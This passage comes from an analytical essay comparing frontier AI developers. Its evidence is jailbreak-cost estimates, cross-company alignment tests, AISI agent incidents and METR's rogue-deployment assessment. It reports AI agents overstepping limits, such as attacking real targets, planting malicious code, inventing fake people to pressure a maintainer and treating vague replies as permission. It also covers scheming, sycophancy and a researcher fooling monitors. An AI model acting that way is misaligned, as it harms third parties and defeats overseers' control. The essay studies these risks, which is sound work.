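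A model may comply with a harmful request once and refuse it the next time, so a single success is weak evidence that an attack works reliably. The researchers looked for a *universal jailbreak*, which they define as an attack that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. They then estimated how much an attacker using their toolkit would have to spend to find one.

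| Model | Developer | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | $58 for all domains tested; $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | None found; more than about $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | None found; more than about $14,000 if one exists |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that it costs $2 to try one candidate attack on a domain and that one candidate in 50 is universal. An attacker would expect to spend about $100. If thousands of candidates all fail, the tester has no success rate and can only say that the cost is probably above some amount. The $14,000 is a lower limit of this kind. It doesn't mean that $14,000 would buy a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and it gives no reason to rank either Anthropic or OpenAI above the other.

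The dollar figure measures how hard an attack is to find with one toolkit. FAR.AI points out that it is not a market price. The figure assumes an attacker who makes little effort, but for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so the cost to a determined expert may be well below the published one. The figure also doesn't depend on how useful the model's answers are, and a cheap jailbreak matters less if the model provides little that an attacker couldn't find elsewhere.

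Human experts have had more success against well-defended models than the toolkit did. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. So "none found" probably means only that a model resists common attacks.

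Even with these reservations, the gap is too large for small errors in the estimates to close. Jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost an attacker at least 240 times as much as jailbreaking Grok 4.5, and at least 45 times as much as jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro. The AI Safety Index published the same month gave Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI the same C+ for risk assessment. That grade is consistent with the jailbreak results because it covers how companies look for danger, but nobody could have predicted the jailbreak costs from it.

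FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. Each defence it calls for is already in production at one or more developers. The peer ceiling for safety frameworks rests on similar reasoning, but it covers written promises, which a developer can copy without being able to keep. Because the defences in the standard already work at competitors, xAI and Google DeepMind would find it hard to argue that the protection their models lacked was impractical.

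### When rivals test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, and a companion post (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models, so the results concern the models themselves and not ChatGPT or the Claude app. The models are now out of date, but few other exercises show so well what a competitor can and can't contribute.

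Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An automated agent built on Claude played the user in thousands of simulated conversations and invented unusual situations. Another copy of Claude scored the models' behaviour, usually without being told which model it was judging. To measure cooperation with misuse, Anthropic averaged scores from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

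Bowman and colleagues found no model egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best models on most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help simulated users with plainly harmful tasks, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some *sycophancy*, flattering or agreeing with users too readily. In the worst cases, which were especially common with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, a model began to encourage a user's apparent delusions.

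OpenAI tested the two Claude models on four things:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were the best of all at following the instructions set by whoever deploys the model when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3.
- **Jailbreaks.** They resisted less well than o3 and o4-mini.
- **Factual questions.** They refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in some tests. o3 and o4-mini refused less and got more wrong.
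- **Scheming.** Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of deceptive behaviour, while Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini did less well.

A rival's findings can be more credible than a self-report because a rival has no reason to overlook faults and has the skill to find them. They are most credible when they go against the rival's own interest. Anthropic gained nothing commercially by reporting that o3 was as well aligned as its own models, so readers can largely trust that result. Its criticism of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would deserve more caution if it stood alone, because a competitor might like to publish such criticism. But OpenAI replied that its own research priorities generally matched the weaknesses Anthropic found, which makes bias a poor explanation for the criticism.

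There are also reasons to trust such findings less. Each company knew that the other was about to publish, and they exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings, which discourages unfair attacks but may also discourage harsh ones. Neither company knew the other's models as well as its own. Anthropic couldn't test o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship at the time, because its tools didn't work with that model. OpenAI acknowledged that Claude had an advantage in its tests of obedience, because some of them used conversations that people had designed to defeat OpenAI's models. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's mistakes. Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons.

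The exercise also depended on the two companies' goodwill. Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's special access after a dispute over terms of use, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

Some of the largest differences in Anthropic's results were between models from the same company. OpenAI was offering o3 and GPT-4o at the same time, but it would have seemed the more careful developer to a judge who looked only at o3 and the less careful one to a judge who looked only at GPT-4o.

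### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI has no model to sell, so the most obvious reason to doubt a rival's findings doesn't apply to it. In 2026 it published several tests of whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task. An Anthropic model did worst in one it ran in July, and an OpenAI model did worst in one it published in September.

The July result came from an ordinary test of hacking ability that went wrong. In 122 runs, AISI had seven models try to break into *cyber ranges*, simulated networks built for practising attacks. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent went beyond the range and acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented fake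 people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

September's test, a simulation from the start, was designed to measure how often a model would attempt a *supply-chain attack*, which means planting malicious code in software that the target relies on. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a hard hacking exercise, earlier attempts have failed, and the internet happens to be reachable. They ran each scenario five times, with another AI model simulating the outside world.

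| Test | Model | Runs | Runs with the behaviour counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, live internet: any unsanctioned action | Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| | Five other models | 44 | 0 |
| September, simulated: attempt to deliver malicious code | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 100 scenarios, 5 times each | 29% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 100 scenarios, 5 times each | 6% |
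| | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | A smaller set | 0% |

Mythos 5's 21% and GPT-6 Astra's 29% are not comparable, because the tests counted different behaviour in different settings. The September comparison shows that newer OpenAI models behaved worse than older ones in this situation. It doesn't show how OpenAI compares with Anthropic, because it included only OpenAI models.

The July test included both companies, but its runs were not independent. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, which left accounts and files online that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) explained that one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions involved an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Nine runs out of 43 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each agent had started afresh.

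Test conditions matter too. In July, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that normally block hacking requests. Nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. Some prompts also contained errors that led agents to believe they could not solve the task without leaving its intended scope. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that, with no network restrictions and the classifiers off, attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising". He may be right, but the other models had internet access as well. Unless the faulty prompts fell mostly on Mythos 5, the test conditions don't explain why it did so much more than the rest.

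In September, Souly and colleagues could vary the conditions one at a time. They took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often and added a sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks on outside targets fell from 26 runs in 50 to 4 in 49. Clearer instructions would therefore prevent most but not all of this behaviour. In 82% of runs in the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to take a particular action. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval. The two older OpenAI models never asked for permission.

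Souly and colleagues regard *simulation awareness* as the main limitation of their results. A model that recognises a simulation may do things it wouldn't do in reality, or may behave better than usual because it suspects a test.

OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra gives the opposite impression from AISI's test. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the model was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings could be accurate, because OpenAI was describing an overall tendency while AISI chose a situation in which recent models had already misbehaved. AISI's result should matter more to a customer who leaves the model alone for hours with a nearly impossible task, though OpenAI's might matter more for routine work. Someone who read only OpenAI's overview would not have known about the problem AISI found.

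In a follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested the two companies' models under the same simulated conditions. They went back to the moment in the July test when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code. They edited the summary that the agent was using as its memory, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it direct questions about the situation.

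With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 runs out of 25. Six of the seven models they compared, including GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and three other Anthropic models, often attacked after the same kind of evidence. Mythos 5 stood out mainly because it gave, more often than any other model, clearly invalid reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated.

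GPT-5.5 made no attacks in September but did poorly in the follow-up, most likely because the September scenarios left a model to think of the attack itself, whereas in the follow-up the attack was already under way. Of the seven models, only Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in the follow-up, but the researchers suspect that it behaved better partly because it noticed that it might be in a test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

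### METR's inspection of four companies

All these tests are run under conditions that somebody has set up. METR wanted to know what AI agents could do inside the companies that build them. By November 2025, it was planning to assess each developer as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public judgement on the industry (METR, 2025).

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first attempt, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their full chains of thought, along with private information about how it used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential details could be made public, and then published a single assessment of all four.

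The main question was whether agents could start a *rogue deployment*, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

On means, the agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

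METR's evidence on opportunity included the work of a researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the role of a misbehaving AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's planning notes. An AI agent does much of its planning in a chain of thought that the company can read, so METR concluded that current models would find the monitors very hard to beat.

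METR judged overall that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months.

No published policy or public model could have supported a conclusion like this. But METR had to make concessions to get the access, and it listed them:

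- Any company could leave the pilot without public notice at any point before it had approved the use of its private information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned this only when it thought the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
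- It tried not to invite salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

Because companies could withdraw silently, readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. The last concession matters most for comparing developers. METR probably learned more about the differences between these four companies than any other outsider, but it published a conclusion about them as a group. Readers can use that conclusion to judge how worried to be about the industry, but not to decide whether Meta monitors its agents better than Google does.

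METR depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledges that this affected the design of the pilot and some smaller decisions. In return, it could release the final publication without the companies' approval, which earlier arrangements had not always allowed. METR stands by its conclusions but wants clearer rules on disclosure in future assessments.

It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second edition seems to have appeared by early December. On 5 November METR published a deeper study of one company, Anthropic. METR staff had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

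METR's deeper access came with heavier redaction. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. In a statement reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026), METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, regretted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the analysis of possible bottlenecks was among the missing parts. Without it, outsiders can't check why METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

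A study of one company can also mislead people who compare companies. Anthropic now has an alarming finding on record because it let METR in. The same thing may be happening at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so counting alarming findings would make the more open company look worse.

### How quickly the results go out of date

AISI spent five months building a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

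Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several weaknesses in the test that AISI disclosed, including that there was no security team to respond to the attack and that a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the older model still failed where both of its successors succeeded.

Comparing one company's model from the spring with another's from the autumn may therefore measure little more than the difference in their release dates. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model on FAR.AI's leaderboard, was two models out of date in AISI's December results. FAR.AI plans to add new models as they appear, but this helps only if it adds every developer's at about the same time. Computing budgets can also distort a comparison. According to AISI's blog, raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes both its measured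 capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

### Testing on the developer's terms

An outsider can test a released model without the developer's help, but needs that help to examine an unreleased one or to switch off a model's filters. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak of its cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that outside testers working for it had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not test the final version properly.

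The safeguards may well have been sound, but the only independent result the public had was for a version that OpenAI had since changed, so people had to take OpenAI's word for the version they would use. OpenAI had no obligation to wait for AISI or to act on AISI's findings. Transformer adds that nothing would have stopped Anthropic from doing the same.

Testers who depend on cooperation also learn less about companies that don't cooperate. METR's pilot covered four of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, and all four were American. Open-weight models are a partial exception, since testers need no permission to examine them. AISI tested the hacking ability of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. That result is evidence of how much harm the models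 could do, but it doesn't show how Z.ai or DeepSeek protects its systems or uses them internally.

### From a model's score to a company's risk

Most of these tests measure part of one term in the formula R = H × p + E. FAR.AI's costs relate to *p*, the chance that safeguards fail, but only for misuse and one model per company. AISI's tests of unsanctioned attacks left out a layer of protection that customers' versions normally include, and adding it back could change the ranking.

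In the September figures, GPT-6 Astra attempted attacks in 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that GPT-6 Astra's classifiers stop 99% of its attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol's stop 90%. Attacks would then get through in 0.29% of GPT-6 Astra's runs (0.29 × 0.01) and 0.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.06 × 0.10). GPT-6 Astra would be about twice as safe in use, despite behaving nearly five times worse in the test. If the classifiers were equally good, GPT-5.6 Sol would still be safer. AISI had a good reason to switch the classifiers off, since it wanted to see how the models themselves behave, but a buyer also needs to know how well the classifiers work.

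How much harm a company's safeguards prevent also depends on its competitors. FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models available. If Grok 4.5 could give an attacker the same help as Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's stronger safeguards would do more to protect its reputation than to protect the public. They would protect the public much more if Claude Fable 5 could give help that no weaker model can. Jailbreak costs alone don't show which of these is true.

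METR prefers to assess a whole company periodically because some risks begin before a model is released. During its autumn investigation at Anthropic, it found three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. A tester limited to Anthropic's public products could not have examined them. Anthropic's staff were already using unreleased models like these to build the next ones.

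## The case that leading developers differ less than their reputations

Some people who follow the industry think a company's current rating is a poor guide to what it will do later, because the leading developers are racing to build the same thing and need the same customers, investors and engineers. They expect even a careful developer to drop its precautions once keeping them means losing the lead. Others question the impartiality of the people who compare AI developers, many of whom have friends, jobs, shares or funding that tie them to one company. A company's reputation may therefore depend partly on its ties to the people judging it.

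### Practices and incentives

Zach Stein-Perlman launched his ratings site in 2024 with the post *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. The site rated OpenAI and Anthropic the least bad companies, and a reader asked how much that should count. The reader thought both companies had reasonable practices but a bad position in the industry, because they depended almost entirely on selling AI. The reader contrasted them with Google DeepMind, whose parent company had many other sources of revenue and whose staff held Alphabet shares, which depended mostly on things other than AI for their value, at least in the short term. Meta, too, was in a different position, since it reportedly wanted language models to become a cheap commodity. The reader was unsure whether to judge the companies by what they were doing or by what their positions would push them to do.

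According to the argument for convergence, customers and investors reward capability much more than caution because capability is easier for them to see. Extra testing and security cost money and delay releases. A developer that accepts the delay when its competitors don't will lose sales, then investment, then the researchers who want to work on the best models. Its leaders must relax the precautions or watch the company become unimportant. Even leaders who sincerely care about safety may relax them, because they think the world is safer with their company at the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, which fits this account.

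If this case is right, good behaviour that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence that a developer would keep its precautions under pressure. Imagine 100 developers, of which 50 would hold firm and 50 would give in. Suppose 45 of the firm developers and 40 of the others publish thorough safety tests today. An observer who sees a developer's tests can then be 53% confident that it would hold firm (45 out of 85), barely more than the 50% they started with. Now suppose 25 of the firm developers have turned down a very profitable release for safety reasons, but only five of the others have. An observer who sees a developer do this can be 83% confident that it would hold firm (25 out of 30).

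The reader's examples do not quite support convergence, because companies with different incentives would be ranked differently rather than tied. A ranking based on incentives has not matched the safety results well so far. Meta has its advertising business and xAI belongs to a rocket company, but both scored far below Anthropic and OpenAI in the 2026 AI Safety Index. Google DeepMind arguably has the best incentives of the leading three, yet in FAR.AI's tests its model was far easier to jailbreak than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Someone who trusts incentives more than practices can reply that these results reflect ordinary conduct, and that incentives will matter most when a company would have to risk its lead to be cautious.

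Public ratings can also miss an advantage that comes from a company's position. Another reader thought that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic because it had far more experience protecting assets. Stein-Perlman shared that impression but could not find objective criteria, based on public information, to capture it.

In the last scores he published, in September 2025, Stein-Perlman gave seven companies between zero and 70% in one category. But no company scored above 5% for protecting model weights and code against the most capable state attackers, and five scored zero. The best score for preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse by customers who build on their models was 14%. The security scores may be too low, for the reason he gave about Google, but the scores suggest that a company can be far ahead in one area and have almost no lead in another. Stein-Perlman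 has also written that a responsible developer need not pause on its own but should speak openly about the risks it sees and what it would do in different circumstances, which he thinks no company has done.

### The complaint that Anthropic gets too much credit

Anthropic has unusually close ties to the people who worry most about AI. Several of its founders and early staff had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the AI safety research. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

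In *Anthropic Is Not Your Friend*, Brangus, an essayist who shares those worries, gives four reasons why people like him think better of the company than they should.

Brangus denies that the industry average is a sensible standard for judging Anthropic. He concedes that OpenAI and xAI are more irresponsible than Anthropic, though he isn't sure about Google DeepMind. But if four companies were opening portals to let in beings more powerful than humans, he argues, nobody should be reassured that one of them sometimes lobbied for portal regulation.

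He also thinks outsiders mistake a lack of public criticism from safety researchers for approval. These researchers often need access to a developer's models, sometimes before release, and many have told him they hold back public criticism to protect the relationship. Outsiders make a similar mistake when they take a researcher's praise for one thing Anthropic did as admiration for the whole company.

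His third reason is that Anthropic's staff are badly placed to notice if their work is making the world worse. Their shares may be worth millions of dollars, and their close friends often work there too. If they decided the work was harmful, they would have to conclude the same about their friends' work and might feel obliged to resign. Brangus accepts that many of them are principled and very able, but he recommends discounting what they say about how well AI safety work is going.

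Finally, he thinks "friend" and "enemy" are the wrong categories for a large organisation. Different people with different incentives run different parts of Anthropic, so some parts will keep a promise that is hard to keep and others will break one. He would treat Anthropic like any big technology company in a very dangerous industry.

The argument about comparison concerns which standard to use, not whether developers are alike. Brangus himself says that two of them are worse. An engineer choosing between job offers from Anthropic and xAI needs to compare the two, while a legislator deciding whether anyone should build such systems without a licence needs an absolute standard. Brangus's claim about silence rests on private conversations that nobody else can check, but it is plausible, because METR has acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with developers affected how it designed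 its inspection of four of them.

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI safety, made a longer and harsher case against Anthropic's leaders in November 2025. As his main example, he wrote that at least two early investors left talks with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, believing that Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. They understood that it would build the strongest models it could for research but release only those that competitors had already matched. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company said advanced the frontier.

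The possible explanations reflect very differently on the company. The investors may have mistaken a description of current plans for a promise. Amodei may have spoken carelessly, changed his mind without telling them, chosen words that would reassure them without binding him, or misled them on purpose. Samin quotes another critic who argues that even carelessness would be serious when a company is raising large sums to build a dangerous technology, and that outsiders should be slower to accept Anthropic's reassurances unless the investors misunderstood Amodei.

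Samin argued that Anthropic's formal governance safeguards may be weaker than they look. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors, but an investor agreement that was not public when he wrote might prevent those directors from dismissing the chief executive. He also thought that a company that must keep raising money will tend to accommodate its investors, whatever its governing documents require.

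He also accused Anthropic of trying to weaken or kill Senate Bill 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. An Anthropic researcher denied that the company had tried to kill the bill. He called the charge of weakening it "complicated", because he thought the company wanted to replace a strong bill that could not become law with a weaker one that could. He also said that he had non-public information pointing in a very different direction from much of Samin's evidence, and that he kept a written list of things that would make him resign. The list is a good precaution against the gradual change of mind that Brangus describes. The private information may be sound, but outsiders cannot check it, and another participant complained that such comments amount to a request for deference.

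### Lowering trust and finding out what is true

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most useful reply to Samin. He agreed that there was evidence of "shady" behaviour by Anthropic and that somebody should collect it. But he thought Samin was mainly trying to lower trust in the company rather than find out what is going on there.

In Ngo's view, someone trying to find out whether Anthropic is trustworthy would ask how far a gap between a leader's words and actions suggests deceit, and how far it suggests that the leader changed his mind. They would also name a standard of behaviour and compare the company with it, because "untrustworthy" means little until the critic says whether Anthropic is less trustworthy than other AI developers, than companies in general, or than some fixed standard requires. Ngo recommended treating Samin's post as a collection of links and mostly ignoring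 the story that connected them.

Samin answered that a conclusion can be simple and still be true, and he asked for particular errors. Ngo cited the claim that Anthropic is as focused on commercial success as OpenAI. The claim sounds reasonable because both companies sell products, but they might differ greatly in the share of staff, computing power or executives' time they give to products rather than safety research. Ngo could not tell whether Samin had looked into this. The example is useful because it turns a claim about character into measurable quantities. The same objection applies to the whole case for convergence, since two companies can look alike from outside and still spend their resources very differently.

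Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. Readers may want to discount his opinion of a competitor's critic for that reason, but his financial interest doesn't affect the merit of his point about standards. He weakened his case by speculating about how Samin's background might have made him suspicious of powerful institutions. One participant objected that the discussion had turned into psychoanalysis of everyone involved, when what mattered was whether Anthropic had made explicit statements and then acted against them.

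That objection is fair, but Ngo's distinction is still needed. A writer who wants to lower trust in a company can mislead while reporting only facts, by leaving out the times when the company kept its word or its competitors behaved worse. Someone defending a company can do the reverse. In either case, a reader can accept the facts and still ask what a fair sample of the company's conduct would look like.

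Some participants doubted that "trust" is the right word, for much the same reason as Brangus. One safety researcher argued that a company is a collection of executives, staff, directors and investors who each control different things. Another participant replied that a company still makes decisions and promises, so people can reasonably ask whether it keeps its promises. Both points seem right. "Is Anthropic trustworthy?" covers too many decisions by too many people to have a clear answer, but a narrower question, such as whether Anthropic will publish a system card with its next model, does have one, and past releases can help predict it.

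One participant suggested that part of the dispute over Anthropic came from different views of how likely an AI catastrophe is. People who think one unlikely see a company making sensible compromises, while people who think one likely see a company speeding up a disaster. If so, the two groups could agree on every fact about Anthropic and still disagree about whether to admire it.

### The complaint that OpenAI gets too much blame

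The opposite complaint is older. In 2022, Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, listed five beliefs about his employer that he considered common and mistaken:

- OpenAI was not working on ways to keep AI under control as it became more capable.
- Most of the people doing such work there had left for Anthropic.
- It was purely a for-profit company.
- It was unaware of the danger of a race between developers.
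- Its leaders dismissed the idea that AI might threaten human survival.

Adam Scholl, a critic of the company, replied that almost nobody held the beliefs about safety research, profit and the race, so Hilton was rebutting weaker criticisms than those people actually made. Few critics thought that OpenAI did no safety research, for instance. Scholl's own complaint was that it had a small department for reducing the danger and a much more productive one for creating it. He accepted that most of the relevant staff had not left for Anthropic, but thought this understated how many important safety-minded people had gone. He thought only the point about the leaders' attitudes fairly answered a common criticism.

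Hilton's list is now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI's staff and structure have changed so much since 2022, but it shows that some faults people attributed to a disliked company could be checked and found false. Scholl's reply shows how a defender can clear a company of crude accusations without answering the serious ones. He also wrote that for years the criticism of OpenAI he heard in private was much harsher than anything in public, because people hoped to keep some influence over the company. This suggests that the silence Brangus describes has protected OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

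Employees of one developer also sometimes speak well of another. In the argument over Samin's post, an OpenAI employee said that he was glad Anthropic existed, that he valued its safety research, and that he did not consider either company untrustworthy.

### Who pays the judges

Some of the people who judge these companies have financial ties to them, which are more direct than friendship. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and much of this money may go to the kind of nonprofit that evaluates AI developers. Transformer estimated the pledges at about $37.8 billion in March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion. Its market value passed $2 trillion when it listed in November, so the pledges could now be worth several times as much.

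Anthropic's framework recommends outside reviewers and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that version, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Karnofsky's own ties show how closely the parties are connected. He co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), one of the largest funders of AI safety work and the main funder of Transformer. He once sat on OpenAI's board, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

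Organisations that evaluate developers have different policies on such money. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, accepts money from large developers. FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from developers' employees. FAR.AI attacked every company's model with the same toolkit. Its lack of a published policy does not show that its jailbreak results are biased, but publishing one would spare readers from wondering whether they are.

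SaferAI's independence from Anthropic is less clear. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), a newsletter essay, SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. The essay needs checking, since it gives $336 million as both Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety and its spending on all causes. Even if the ties are as described, SaferAI has not consistently favored Anthropic. The same essay reports that SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, and SaferAI's later study of safety frameworks put Anthropic almost level with OpenAI.

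Money can influence oversight even if nobody intends favouritism. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* (2026) argues this about effective altruism; "Moloch" is a nickname for a harmful outcome of many people's reasonable choices. Idealistic people join AI companies, become rich and donate to organisations that oversee those companies. The donors may prefer overseers whose conclusions the industry can accept, and the others then struggle to pay their staff. The Next Web adds that the money comes from the same handful of companies, whether through founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets.

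This would make judges too lenient towards the whole industry, which is a different error from ranking Anthropic too high. A group might lose funding for wanting to stop frontier development altogether, but it could rank any developer first without that risk. The personal and financial ties to Anthropic are a better reason to suspect favouritism towards it.

The pool of judges has also widened. An article in Transformer argued that AI safety research had become insular, but one reader commented that this criticism was a few years out of date, because government institutes, universities, start-ups and nonprofits now do such research as well. AISI is a government body, so it does not need donations from any developer's staff.

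### How large the differences are

The measured differences between developers are too large for all of them to be much the same. The other six companies scored well below the leading three in the 2026 AI Safety Index, and xAI's model was hundreds of times cheaper to jailbreak than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. A reviewer's friendships might raise a governance grade, but they can't explain why thousands of automated attacks failed against one model and succeeded cheaply against another.

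The case for convergence is more believable for the leading three, whose grades are much closer together, but a small difference at the top may matter more than a large one further down. In the earlier example, the very capable developer A has a hazard of 100 and a risk of 1.0, while the weaker developer B has a risk of 0.5. If the chance that A's safeguards fail rose from 1.0% to 1.2%, its risk would rise to 1.2. No letter grade would show that increase, though it equals 40% of B's entire risk.

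This is a good reason to care about small improvements at the leading companies. But the differences that matter may be too small for any current rating to detect, so it is not a good reason to trust a ranking of those companies.

### What would change people's minds

If competition makes developers more alike, the gaps between them should shrink as the race intensifies. The last two editions of the Index show mixed results. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grew from 0.36 to 0.38 points, while its lead over Meta shrank from 1.57 to 1.34. Two editions seven months apart are too few to show a trend, and developers' documents may converge faster or slower than their conduct, but several more years of scores would be useful.

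A choice that lost a developer money would be stronger evidence. If Anthropic or OpenAI kept an expensive precaution for a year while losing customers to competitors without it, believers in convergence would have to accept that the company really was different, at least in that respect. If Anthropic, now that it answers to public shareholders, dropped the practices that distinguish it, its admirers should conclude that those practices depended on circumstances.

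One could test the complaint about loyalty by comparing how judges with and without ties to a developer grade it on the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute could do part of this, but it keeps individual grades confidential. If both groups graded Anthropic similarly, Brangus would have to limit his complaint to informal reputation. If judges with ties to Anthropic consistently graded it higher, people who rely on their opinion should lower their estimate of the company.

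Developers could settle some of the disputed facts themselves. Anthropic could show whether the directors its Trust elects are free to dismiss the chief executive, and every developer could publish the share of its staff and computing power that goes to safety research.

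## How seeing a rival as an outgroup distorts judgement

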